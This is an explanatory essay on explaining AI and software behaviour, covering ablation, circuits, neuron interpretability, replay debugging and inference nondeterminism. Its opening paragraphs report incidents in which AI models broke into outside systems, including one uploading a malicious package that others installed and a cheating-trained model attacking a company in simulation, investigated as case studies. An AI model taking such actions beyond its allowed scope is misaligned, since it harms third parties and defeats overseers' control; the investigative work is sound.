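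Claude Mythos 5's behaviour was harder to explain. It uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. In July Anthropic explained the upload as a mistake, because the model kept writing that it was in a simulation. By September the company considered that explanation too generous. When investigators showed the model the evidence one piece at a time, without the rest of the record, it judged 79 per cent of the pieces to come from real systems. During the exercise, it had clearly made that judgement for about 1 per cent of its actions.

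When the model was about to adopt its plan, the investigators also added evidence that the internet was real. With this evidence, the model wrote that the target might be real about 88 per cent of the time, up from about 11 per cent, but it went ahead about 45 per cent of the time either way. A flat statement that the host was on the public internet, however, stopped it from uploading the package by its original route.

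A reminder to leave other systems alone stopped the model 90 per cent of the time if it came immediately before the next action, but only 40 per cent if it came three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects that the model's own recent actions gave it a kind of momentum. This explains the behaviour better than the company's two labels for it, "biased reasoning" and "recklessness", which mostly describe what the model did.

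Evidence from inside the network added little. Of 234 actions where the model referred to a simulation, 44 had activations that the natural language autoencoder translated as a sign that the environment was real. Anthropic called its internal evidence inconclusive on its own and said that results from edited records are sensitive to how investigators set up the experiment.

The company then looked for a cause in training but found no single one. Milder forms of biased reasoning occurred during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful attempts at tasks, but they didn't become more common as this stage went on. Adding more training environments designed to teach good behaviour reduced the problem.

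In a related experiment, Anthropic trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 in environments that encouraged it to cheat on its tasks. That version carried out a simulated attack on the AI company Hugging Face in 38 per cent of runs, while eight production models never did. The experiment shows that training can cause this kind of behaviour, but not that training caused the Mythos 5 incident.

In another of the incidents, an unreleased research model broke into other organisations' systems and stopped when it came across a real company's name. The investigators restarted it from that point many times, and it backed off within ten actions in 5.5 per cent of the attempts. When they replaced the name with a fictitious one, it never did. The real name helps explain why the model could stop, but it usually carried on from the same point. Language models typically choose their words partly at random,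 so an explanation of why it stopped the first time may also have to include the random choices in that run.

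## Which components an explanation needs

Anthropic's investigators explained their models' break-ins mostly by what was in the models' context and said little about the networks' components. An explanation has to mention a component only if it is epistemically relevant. Humphreys gave no general test for relevance, but it depends partly on what the person asking needs to do and partly on whether the component affected the result.

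### What different people need to know

On Zednik's account, an element is epistemically relevant to someone who knows about it and can cite it to explain another element or the system's output. The element may be physical, such as the magnetisation of a piece of memory; mathematical, such as a string of binary digits; or a reason, such as the goal that the string represents. Zednik considers all of these equally real but doesn't expect them to be equally useful to everyone.

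An explanation for the refused loan applicant needs to include her income of 50,000, her debts of 35,000 and the limit of 20,000. From these she can work out that paying off 5,000 of her debts would get her the loan. She doesn't need to know that the program stores her margin, or where it is stored.

An auditor who is checking for discrimination needs to know whether the system uses birthplace, or something that tends to go with it, such as a postcode. Zednik remarks that people in her position have to study the world more than the inside of the machine. He retells a story, probably untrue, about a neural network that was trained to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones. All the photographs of friendly tanks were taken in sunny weather and all those of enemy tanks in cloudy weather, so the network learned to recognise the weather instead. Someone deciding whether to trust that network needs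 to know that it relies on the weather, but doesn't need to know which of its units respond to clouds.

The program's maintainer does need to know about its internal components. In the C version that dropped remainders, the division explained the error. But even for an engineer, the smallest components may be the wrong ones to cite. Zednik points out that neural networks often learn to represent abstract properties that don't correspond to any single weight, and that these representations explain more than the weights do.

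An explanation must also be correct to be useful. An applicant might like to know that her postcode counted against her, but that doesn't explain the decision if the program never read her postcode. People therefore need ways to test whether a component contributed.

### Ablation, faithfulness, completeness and minimality

The simplest test is ablation, in which researchers switch a component off and see whether the output changes. They usually replace its value with zero or with its value for some other input, and the choice can change the result. The small loan network refused the applicant because its hidden unit A, at 125, was smaller than unit B, at 130. Setting A to zero doesn't change the decision, because zero is also smaller than 130, so this test would miss A's role. But for an applicant with an income of 90,000 and debts of 30,000, A is 200, and replacing 125 with 200 turns the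 refusal into an approval.

Researchers often test a group of components together, and call the group and its internal connections a circuit. In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for a good circuit while tracing how the language model GPT-2 identifies which of two people in a sentence received something.

A circuit is faithful if it behaves like the whole network when researchers ablate everything outside it. It is complete if it includes every component that contributes to the behaviour, including any that take over when others fail. To test completeness, researchers remove the same components from the circuit and from the whole network, and check that the two still behave alike. A circuit is minimal if each of its components affects the behaviour, at least once some of the others are removed.

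### When either of two causes is enough

Ablating one component at a time can miss every component that matters. Suppose the bank's program also looks applicants up in two databases, both copied from the courts' register of bankruptcies, and refuses anyone who is in either. Logicians call this an OR, because one input being on is enough for a refusal. For a bankrupt applicant both inputs are on, so ablating either one alone doesn't change the decision.

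| What researchers ablate | Decision for a bankrupt applicant |
|---|---|
| Nothing | refuse |
| The first database | refuse |
| The second database | refuse |
| Both databases | approve |

Someone who removed the first database, restored it and then removed the second would conclude that neither mattered, even though the program refuses the applicant only because of them. Philosophers call this overdetermination, since either cause would have been enough on its own.

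*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a critique of interpretability research, works through an example with the same structure, a program with two databases that refuses bankrupt applicants and approves solvent ones. A circuit that contains only the first database is faithful, because it makes the same decisions as the program, and no faithful circuit is smaller. The same is true of a circuit that contains only the second database. Preferring the simpler circuit doesn't help to choose between them, because swapping the two databases would leave the program unchanged.

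The completeness test shows that a circuit containing only the first database is missing something. Removing that database from the circuit leaves no check, so the bankrupt applicant gets her loan, but removing it from the whole program changes nothing, because the second database still lists her. Only the circuit with both databases is complete. It is also minimal in Wang and colleagues' sense, because each database makes a difference once the other is removed.

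Switching a component on can reveal an effect that doesn't show when it is switched off. If a clerk enters a solvent applicant in the first database by mistake, the program refuses her, but an explanation that mentioned only the second database would predict an approval. A bankrupt applicant also needs to know about both databases, because if a court cancels her bankruptcy and she gets only one of them corrected, the bank will refuse her again.

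### Self-repair in language models

Language models have less obvious backups. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a Google DeepMind model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. A language model gives every possible next word a score, which each of its layers can raise or lower. The researchers measured how much each layer directly contributed to the score of the model's most likely word. They then ablated the layer, replacing its output with what it had produced for other prompts, and measured how far the score fell.

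The researchers expected that ablating a layer would lower the score of the most likely word by at least the layer's own contribution, and by more if later layers relied on it. For most layers the score fell by less, because later layers changed what they did. When the researchers ablated attention layer 18 in one example, attention layer 20 contributed much more than before. Some late layers normally lower the score, and after the ablation they lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these changes made up for about 70 per cent of the loss, so ablating a layer that had contributed 10 points would lower the score by only about 3.

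Wang and colleagues had already seen such backups in GPT-2 and suspected that they came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns to work without them. But Google DeepMind had trained its model without dropout. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training may occasionally break components by accident, which would favour networks that still work when this happens.

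They ablated whole layers of one model and tested only factual recall. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) extended the finding to single attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer, in several model families. It found that the repair was incomplete and varied a lot between prompts. Researchers were still studying such corrections in September 2026, in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026).

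A small effect from ablation therefore doesn't show that a component is unimportant. It may even suggest that the component is important, since McGrath and colleagues think that networks are more likely to compensate for the loss of more important components. They also ask whether the component responsible for an answer is the layer that contributed to it in the intact network or the layers that would have compensated if that layer had been ablated.

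Which components an explanation needs depends on what the person asking wants to do. Both of the bank's databases listed the applicant, so an explanation of why the bank refused her should include both. In the language model, layer 20 made its extra contribution only after someone had disabled layer 18, so that contribution doesn't help explain the original answer. But an engineer who wants to stop the model from giving that answer has to intervene on both layers.

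### The Donkey Kong transistor

Even a correct finding that a component matters may explain very little. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied neuroscience methods to a processor that engineers already understand completely, the MOS 6502 used in early home computers. Using an exact simulation of its 3,510 transistors, they removed one transistor at a time and checked whether three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, would still start.

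Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing one of some others stopped only one game, so a researcher who knew nothing about computers might conclude that a particular transistor was responsible for Donkey Kong. Jonas and Kording call such a conclusion "grossly misleading" because the transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding binary digits, that are not specific to Donkey Kong.

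The ablations correctly showed that the game needed the transistor, but not what the transistor did. An engineer would explain that the processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, sends two numbers to the part that adds them, and stores the result. This explanation mentions groups of transistors, such as the registers that hold numbers, but hardly mentions individual ones. The simulation produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data a second, covering every transistor and wire, but the neuroscientists' methods didn't recover this organisation from the data.

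Jonas and Kording think the ablations would have been more informative if they could have made the processor repeat a single operation. People who study language models can get closer to this, because they can write any number of prompts that differ in only one respect. They can also replace a value instead of just deleting it. When Anthropic's researchers substituted California for Texas, they learned what the component stood for as well as that the model needed it.

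### Many explanations of one network

Rival explanations can also pass the same tests equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network to compute XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three units each, so they could try every possible circuit.

In one study, 85 circuits computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. When the units in these circuits were interpreted as logic gates, such as AND or OR, each circuit had an average of 535.8 interpretations consistent with its activations, which makes more than 45,000 explanations in all.

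Some of these explanations conflict. One way to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1, then whether only the second is, and output 1 if either is true. These are different algorithms for the same task, like the two for the bank's lending rule.

The search for circuits tested only whether each one could do the whole task alone. Some of the 85 circuits may therefore be sufficient but incomplete, like the circuits with a single database. But the researchers also used a stricter test, similar to Geiger and colleagues', which compares changes to the network with changes to a proposed program. The two XOR programs they tried both passed perfectly, and together they fitted the network in 159 different ways.

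Wider networks had even more explanations. Widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of interpreted circuits from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Language models have far more to learn, so they may have fewer rival explanations for their size. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger models has to show why.

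### Explanations of random networks

Some explanations may not describe anything the network has learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond, because it tested many points in the brain without correcting for those that would pass by chance.

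Interpretability researchers can run a similar check on a network with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, so a method that finds learned concepts in it must be wrong. Several popular methods, including some that rely on interventions, have produced plausible results on random networks.

The paper's own experiments used probes, which are simple models trained to predict something from a network's activations. One probe predicted whether film reviews were positive or negative from the activations of BERT, an early language model. It did much better than guessing at every layer. But probes also did well on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, and at no layer were the results for the trained network statistically distinguishable from those for the copies. Random layers scramble the words they receive without erasing them, so a probe can presumably still detect a word like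 "awful".

In another experiment, which supported an earlier finding, a probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a small language model, Pythia-160m. Much of this information was already in the numbers that represent each word before the first layer. But the probe did clearly better on the last layers of the trained network than on random layers, so the model had learned to represent location more accurately than its input did.

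Comparing a trained network with random ones is the simplest remedy the paper proposes. It gives a formula for how surprising a result would be if the network had learned nothing relevant:

p = (1 + random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + random networks tested)

If a researcher tests 20 random networks and none scores as well as the trained one, p is 1/21, or just under 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance. Many of these comparisons take little compute because they need no retraining.

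This remedy doesn't help with rival explanations that all fit the trained network. For those, the paper recommends that researchers state exactly which questions an explanation should answer, try a wider range of interventions, and report every explanation that still fits instead of picking one. For example, after ablating the bank's databases one at a time, they should report that either database is enough. Choosing the simplest explanation is less reliable. It didn't single out one explanation in Méloux and colleagues' experiments, and they doubt that anyone should dismiss a completely different explanation just because it has one more component.

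Another question is whether an explanation has to be unique. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe different underlying entities but make the same predictions. An engineer who wants to change a network's output may be satisfied with any explanation that lets her do so. An auditor of a network that assesses applicants should be more careful, because two explanations that predict the same decisions for every applicant so far may predict different decisions for the next one.

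### Why neurons seemed unreadable

Researchers also disagree about whether individual neurons are the right components to mention in an explanation. These neurons are the hidden units in the layers that alternate with a language model's attention layers.

Many neurons in neural networks seem to respond to unrelated things, and researchers call these neurons polysemantic. A famous one in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, which Anthropic explored with small artificial models in *Toy Models of Superposition* in 2022. On this view, a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a pattern of activation across several neurons. Researchers observe polysemanticity directly, but superposition is only one possible reason for it, as *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points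 out.

Suppose a network has only two neurons but has to represent three concepts.

| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 1 | 0 |
| Cars | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Taxes | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To detect a concept, the network multiplies the current activations by the numbers in that concept's row and adds the products. For a text about dogs, this gives 1 for dogs and −0.5 for both cars and taxes. Setting negative results to zero leaves only dogs. The same method works for a text about only cars or only taxes. If a text is about both, the two patterns add up to −1 and 0, and the network gets only 0.5 for cars and 0.5 for taxes. The scheme therefore works best when the concepts rarely occur together.

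A researcher who looked only at neuron 1 would see the same value for cars as for taxes. If networks work like this, researchers have to find the patterns first. Many trained sparse autoencoders to do this, which are second networks that translate activations into a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Circuit tracing uses features from a similar tool. But the explanation then describes the second network, which only approximates the original.

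### The case for reading single neurons

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition, including some he had helped to publish. He had studied InceptionV1, an old image network whose last layer had almost no interpretable neurons, and he now blames the network's design for this. When he added more recent design improvements but kept the network's size and training data the same, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret.

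He also examined the language model Qwen3-32B, counting the positive and negative sides of each neuron's activation separately. He estimated that about 90 per cent of these sides had one main job and about 7 per cent had two related jobs. He didn't yet understand another 2 to 4 per cent. He thinks a neuron's seemingly unrelated jobs often developed from one another. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy". He warns that the percentages depend on how many weak activations a researcher includes and on what counts as one job.

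Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, followed in November with experiments on another Qwen model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token (a word or part of a word) through only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. For each token, they kept the 320 most strongly activated of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts, about 8 per cent, and set the rest to zero. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by only 2.9 per cent.

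They also had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does. Given only this description, another model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This test isn't very demanding, since random text is usually about something else. In a harder test, they ablated a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description. This repaired 73 per cent of the damage that they considered repairable.

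*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons do to the output as well as what activates them. When a neuron fires, it adds a fixed list of numbers, multiplied by its activation, to the values that later layers use. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds both to John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and to the Gospel writer John. Its effect on the output shows what the two have in common, because it adds "John" in both cases.

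A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the sampled cases. This is evidence against the idea that single neurons usually add an unreadable mixture to the output, but a neuron may still make different contributions on different occasions.

Whether the John neuron has a single meaning depends on how "single meaning" is defined. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists several criteria that researchers use, such as firing on a coherent set of inputs, having a short description and playing a single causal role, and notes that a unit can pass one and fail another. The John neuron fails the coherence criterion if the inputs have to share a subject, but it may well pass the others. Some of the disagreement about neurons may therefore be about which definition to use.

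Neurons can also be useful without being perfectly readable. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used individual neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in models.

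Some evidence favours components other than single neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, an image network from 2012, certain patterns across many neurons were easier to interpret than single neurons and reflected the network's function more accurately. Cammarata could reply that AlexNet, like InceptionV1, has an old design.

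Another objection applies to modern models too. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that Goodfire's results depend on the texts it used, and asks for tests on gibberish, on prompts with new patterns for the model to learn, and on attempts to get around a model's safety training. The rise of 2.9 per cent is an average, so the discarded neurons could make little difference to ordinary text but a large difference to the rare text that a safety investigator cares about.

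### Whether readable parts explain the whole

Goodfire's figure of 320 neurons comes from a single model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters and measured how many neurons each model needed per token to keep its loss from rising by more than 2.9 per cent. The table covers the dense models, which use all their neurons for every token.

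| Family | Smallest and largest model (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million, 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion, 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 billion, 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 billion, 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so it still needed about 20 times as many. When inneratom-ai included an expert that processes every token, which Goodfire had left untouched, the share of active neurons that Goodfire's method kept in its model rose from 7.8 to about 18 per cent.

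These results are compatible with Goodfire's main claim, since a model could need 286,000 neurons for a single token and each could still be easy to read. But reading their descriptions at one per second would take more than three days nonstop. The reader would then know what each neuron contributed but might not understand how they worked together, just as a list of what every transistor does might not explain how a processor works. A mechanistic explanation also has to describe how the parts interact, including the attention layers, which contain none of these neurons.

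Many questions can be answered with far fewer neurons, though. The model needs the 286,000 to predict text almost as well as usual, including getting the grammar, spelling and style right. Someone who wants to know why a model answered "Austin" and not "Sacramento" can ignore most of them. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons are as sparse a set of components as sparse autoencoder features, and developed a way to trace circuits through them. Going back to neurons therefore doesn't have to make explanations longer. But Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so even the answer to a narrow question may have to mention more than one or two.

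Creel called neurons "insufficiently explanatory". Recent evidence suggests that she was too pessimistic about how much people can learn from a single neuron, at least in current language models. But she was right that a neuron is rarely enough to explain what the whole network does, and this is true even of readable neurons.

How much a neuron explains also depends on who is asking. Suppose the bank used a large network with a neuron that fired for applicants born abroad, and ablating it turned the applicant's refusal into an approval. The auditor would learn a great deal from that one neuron, but an engineer repairing the network would also need to know which other components use its output. If the ablation changed nothing, the auditor still couldn't rule out discrimination, because other neurons might have compensated. In either case, the auditor would need the network's activations for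 this applicant, because the weights don't show how strongly the neuron fired in the applicant's case.

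## Internal states that vanish during a run

An auditor may want to know how strongly a neuron fired for one applicant, but the network has already overwritten that number, like the refused applicant's margin of 15,000. In many systems people can recompute such values, though Creel thought they were often hard to recover.

### What disappears

A run leaves behind its output and whatever the programmers arranged to save. Much of the rest disappears within a fraction of a second.

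| Transient state | Example | What would bring it back |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate variable | The margin of 15,000 | The code and the inputs |
| Order in which threads ran | Whether one thread read a debt before or after another changed it | A record of every switch between threads |
| Cache contents | An out-of-date copy of a debt | A record of when the computer made the copy |
| Random draw | The word a language model picked from several likely ones | The seed, or the finished text |
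| Activation | How strongly a neuron fired for one applicant | The weights, the input and the order of the arithmetic |
| Batch | How many other requests a server was processing at the same time | The server's own records |

A thread is a series of instructions that runs alongside others in the same program. The operating system repeatedly selects which thread runs on the processor. A cache holds copies of data that would be slow to fetch again. Programs usually compute their "random" numbers from a starting number called a seed, so the same seed produces the same numbers. A batch is a group of requests that a server processes together because this is faster than processing them separately.

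### Recomputing a state instead of storing it

The argument that nobody needs to store these states goes like this:

1. A program is deterministic if its code, settings and inputs fix every state it passes through.
2. Suppose the bank's program is deterministic, and the bank has kept the code, settings and inputs for a run.
3. Anyone who runs the program again with them will then take it through the same states in the same order.
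4. So the bank can recover any transient state later without having stored it.

For the refused applicant, the bank would need to keep her income, her debt and the version of the program that ran that day. A year later, an engineer could run that version on the same figures, pause it after the subtraction and read off 15,000.

The argument fails if something the bank didn't keep affects the run. Suppose the loan program looks up each applicant's debt in a database where a second program records repayments. The applicant owes 35,000 when the run starts, and the second program records a repayment of 10,000 during the run. If the loan program looks up the debt before that, her margin is 15,000 and it refuses her, but if it looks afterward, her margin is 25,000 and it approves her. Programmers call this a race because the result depends on which program reaches the database first.

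If the program refused her, an engineer who reruns it the next day will see an approval, because the database now holds 25,000. The code is the same and the processor made no mistake, but the bank did not save one of the inputs, the figure the program read the first time. If it had, the rerun would produce 15,000 again.

### How rr replays a program

Deterministic replay puts this argument into practice. *Replay Debugging of Complex Real-Time Systems* (Sundmark, Thane and colleagues, 2003) describes its use on the control system of an industrial robot and, on a smaller scale, on a military aircraft's radar. A widely used tool of this kind is rr, a free debugger that began at Mozilla. *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) explains how rr works.

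The design of rr relies on processors being mostly deterministic. If rr saves everything that enters a program from outside, the processor can recompute the rest. A program has to ask the operating system whenever it wants to read a file or receive data from a network, and rr saves the results of these requests. It also saves the points at which the operating system interrupted the program or switched between threads. To locate these points exactly, rr uses a processor counter that measures the program's progress. A clock wouldn't work because the program may run faster or slower the second time.

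During replay, the processor runs the program's instructions again, but rr supplies the saved answers instead of passing requests to the operating system. With a few exceptions, every value in the program's memory is the same as in the original run. In the bank's case, rr would have saved the 35,000 when the loan program read it, so the replay would give a margin of 15,000 even if the database had since changed.

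Threads running on separate processor cores can race to access the same memory, and recording every access would be slow, so rr runs only one thread at a time. O'Callahan and colleagues' measurements show that this adds little time to programs that mostly do one thing at a time, but a lot to programs that do many things at once. Times are given as multiples of a normal run's time, and the last column excludes copies of the files each program used.

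| Task | Time to record | Time to replay | Compressed data saved per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox tests | 1.49 | 1.01 | 0.79 MB |
| JavaScript speed test | 1.79 | 1.56 | 0.08 MB |
| Network test of a file server | 1.57 | 1.23 | 6.85 MB |
| Compiling a large program in parallel | 7.85 | 11.93 | 15.82 MB |

Storing every intermediate result would take far more space. A processor that carries out a billion steps a second, each producing an 8-byte number, would generate 8 gigabytes a second, about 10,000 times what rr saved for the Firefox tests.

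People disagree about whether even rr's logs are small enough. *Lightweight Record-and-Replay for Intermittent Tests Failures* (2019) calls them "quite large" and proposes recording only the messages between threads and the order in which the threads ran. O'Callahan and colleagues say, in effect, that storage has not been a concern for rr's users in practice. But those users are mostly programmers who record a run to find a bug, and storage might be a concern for a bank that recorded every loan decision for years.

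Replay can also fail. If another program overwrites an input file at the wrong moment, the replay may read different data from the original run. The method also doesn't work for programs that share memory with others that rr isn't recording, or on processors that can't reliably count a program's progress. Most importantly, rr can't recover a run unless somebody turned rr on beforehand.

### Logging, sampling and the effect of watching

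Most programs keep logs. A programmer decides in advance which values matter and adds instructions to save them. This takes little storage, but if she saved only the program's decisions, nobody can later tell from the log how close those decisions were. Another option is sampling, in which the computer saves a value at regular intervals. This works well for something that changes slowly, like the amount of fuel in a tank, but can miss anything brief.

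Replay lets people wait until they know what went wrong before deciding what to look at. It also works well with logging. *OmniLink* (2026) describes a tool that checks a program's logs against its specification while rr records the same run. When the tool finds a suspicious log entry, an engineer can replay the run, pause it at that entry's timestamp, and inspect values that were never logged. The approach worked on every system tested, except for faults that arise because processor cores see changes to memory in different orders. Those faults can't occur under rr, which runs only one thread at a time.

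That exception is part of the wider problem that observing a program can change what it does. Suppose the bank's engineers hear that some applicants get the wrong decision when a repayment arrives at a bad moment. One of them adds an instruction that logs the debt just before the program looks it up. Writing to the log takes a little time, so the repayment now usually reaches the database before the lookup, and the fault stops. When she removes the instruction, the fault comes back. Programmers call such a fault a heisenbug, after the physicist Werner Heisenberg.

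Replay doesn't fully solve this, because rr also changes a program's timing. O'Callahan and colleagues found that some bugs never appeared while rr was recording. They added a "chaos mode" that switches between threads more randomly, which reproduced many of these bugs. rr still records each run accurately, but if the bug doesn't occur in a run, the engineer has to keep recording until it does.

### Storing a language model's activations

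Language models produce transient states in enormous quantities. Suppose a large model has 126 layers, and each layer passes on a list of 16,384 numbers for every token. At 2 bytes a number, saving these lists takes

126 × 16,384 × 2 = 4,128,768 bytes

or about 4.1 megabytes per token. A thousand tokens would take 4.1 gigabytes, while the text itself is only a few kilobytes. The activations therefore take up about a million times as much space as the words. A service that handled a million such texts a day would have to store 4.1 petabytes daily, and this leaves out the neurons inside each layer, which are usually more numerous than the numbers it passes on.

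Anyone with the weights and the text can compute the activations again, as interpretability researchers do when they study an old conversation. They don't have to repeat the random choices that produced the text, because the text already contains the results. To recover the activations behind the tenth word of an answer, for example, an engineer gives the model the prompt and the first nine words.

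She might still need the random draw to explain the tenth word itself. If the model gave "cat" a probability of 60 per cent and "kitten" 40 per cent, the activations can explain those probabilities, but she would need the random number or the seed to explain why the model wrote "kitten" on this occasion.

### Why the same prompt can give different answers

Companies can set a model's temperature to 0 so that it always picks the most probable token instead of drawing one at random. Even then, the same prompt often gives different answers, which suggests that something else is changing the activations.

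The order in which a computer adds numbers can change the result because of rounding. Computers store most of a network's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. With three digits, 1,000 + 4 is 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if the computer first adds 4 + 4 and then adds the 8 to 1,000, the sum is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Real systems keep more digits, but the order can still affect the result.

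Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company released in September 2025, shows that a common explanation for the varying order, that the cores of a graphics processor finish their work in an unpredictable sequence, is mostly wrong for language models. Programmers have arranged for the cores to combine their results in a fixed order, at least in the operations that a model uses to answer a prompt. So when a graphics processor multiplies the same two tables of numbers repeatedly, it gets exactly the same result every time.

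The order of the additions depends on the batch size. When a server is busy, each core can add up all the numbers for one request. When it is quiet, some cores would be idle, so the software splits one request's sum among several cores and then combines the parts. In the three-digit example, a busy server might get 1,000 and a quiet one 1,010. The server is deterministic in the sense that the same set of requests always gives the same answers. But a user controls only her own request and can't know how many other people are using the server.

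To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab gave the model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. At the next token, 992 responses continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

The remedy is to add the numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. This is hardest for attention, where the sums can be very long. Software normally splits such a sum into as many equal parts as it needs to keep the cores busy, for example four parts of 250 terms. The lab instead fixed the size of the parts, so 1,000 terms always become three parts of 256 and one of 232. With these changes, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

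They also made the server slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26, although the lab had not tried hard to speed up its code. Some developers may accept the slowdown for reasons unrelated to explanation. In reinforcement learning, one program generates a model's answers and another updates its weights, and the two often round differently. In one of the lab's experiments, training collapsed partway through unless the researchers corrected for the difference or made the two programs' results match exactly.

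In the same month, LMSYS built on this work in *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), which announced a deterministic mode for SGLang, a program for running language models. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that, besides batch size, the number and type of graphics processors can change the answers. The problem is worst in models that reason at length before answering, because a tiny rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different line of reasoning and sometimes to a less accurate answer. Anyone who wants to repeat a run exactly therefore needs a record of the hardware as well as the prompt.

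Explaining an answer may not require repeating the run exactly. All 1,000 answers gave the same date of birth, so rounding doesn't help to explain why the model gave that date. It does help to explain why 8 answers continued with "New York City", presumably because the two continuations were almost equally probable. An engineer can also give the model a saved answer instead of asking it to write a new one, so that rounding differences can't change the words. The activations should then be close to the originals, though perhaps not close enough to explain a choice between two almost equally probable continuations.

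### Three bugs in Claude's servers

In August 2025 some users complained that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers than before. The company's engineers eventually traced the problem to three separate faults in the software that runs the models, not to the models' weights, according to *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025). The faults overlapped, which made the reports look contradictory.

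One fault sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts. It began on 5 August and at first affected about 0.8 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. On 29 August a routine change in how the company spread requests among its servers increased that share, which reached 16 per cent in the worst hour. Another fault occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an answer in English might contain Thai characters.

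The remaining fault was the hardest to find. The models computed the probability of each token in a 16-bit format, but the compiler converted some operations to 32 bits to make them faster. Different parts of the system could then rank different tokens as the most probable, and the most probable token sometimes dropped out of consideration. Engineers had added a workaround in December 2024. In August 2025 they rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying cause. This exposed a different bug in a fast method for finding the most probable tokens. The method gave completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

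Whether the bug appeared depended on which operations ran before and after it, and on whether engineers had turned on their debugging tools. The same prompt could work on one attempt and fail on the next. The company's privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, so they often couldn't examine the answers users had complained about.

They found the cause anyway, by writing a small test program that triggered the bug on Google's AI chips and gave correct results on ordinary processors. They confirmed that the bug had affected Claude Haiku 3.5. They could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4 but undid the change there too as a precaution.

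Anthropic could therefore explain why its models had been giving bad answers, and fix the problem, without recovering the transient states behind any particular bad answer. But a user might never find out whether one strange reply in late August came from the compiler bug, a misdirected request or the model itself, unless the company still had the conversation and a record of which server had handled it.

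### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008 an Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet when its nose suddenly dropped. This threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt to the ceiling. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau investigated for three years. Its report, *In-flight upset* (2011), explains almost everything about the accident except how it began.

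The aircraft had three units that measured its speed, altitude and angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the air. If this angle is too large, the wings can lose lift, so the flight computers push the nose down. Two minutes before the accident, one unit started sending brief false readings, including an angle of attack of 50.6 degrees when the true angle was about 2.1.

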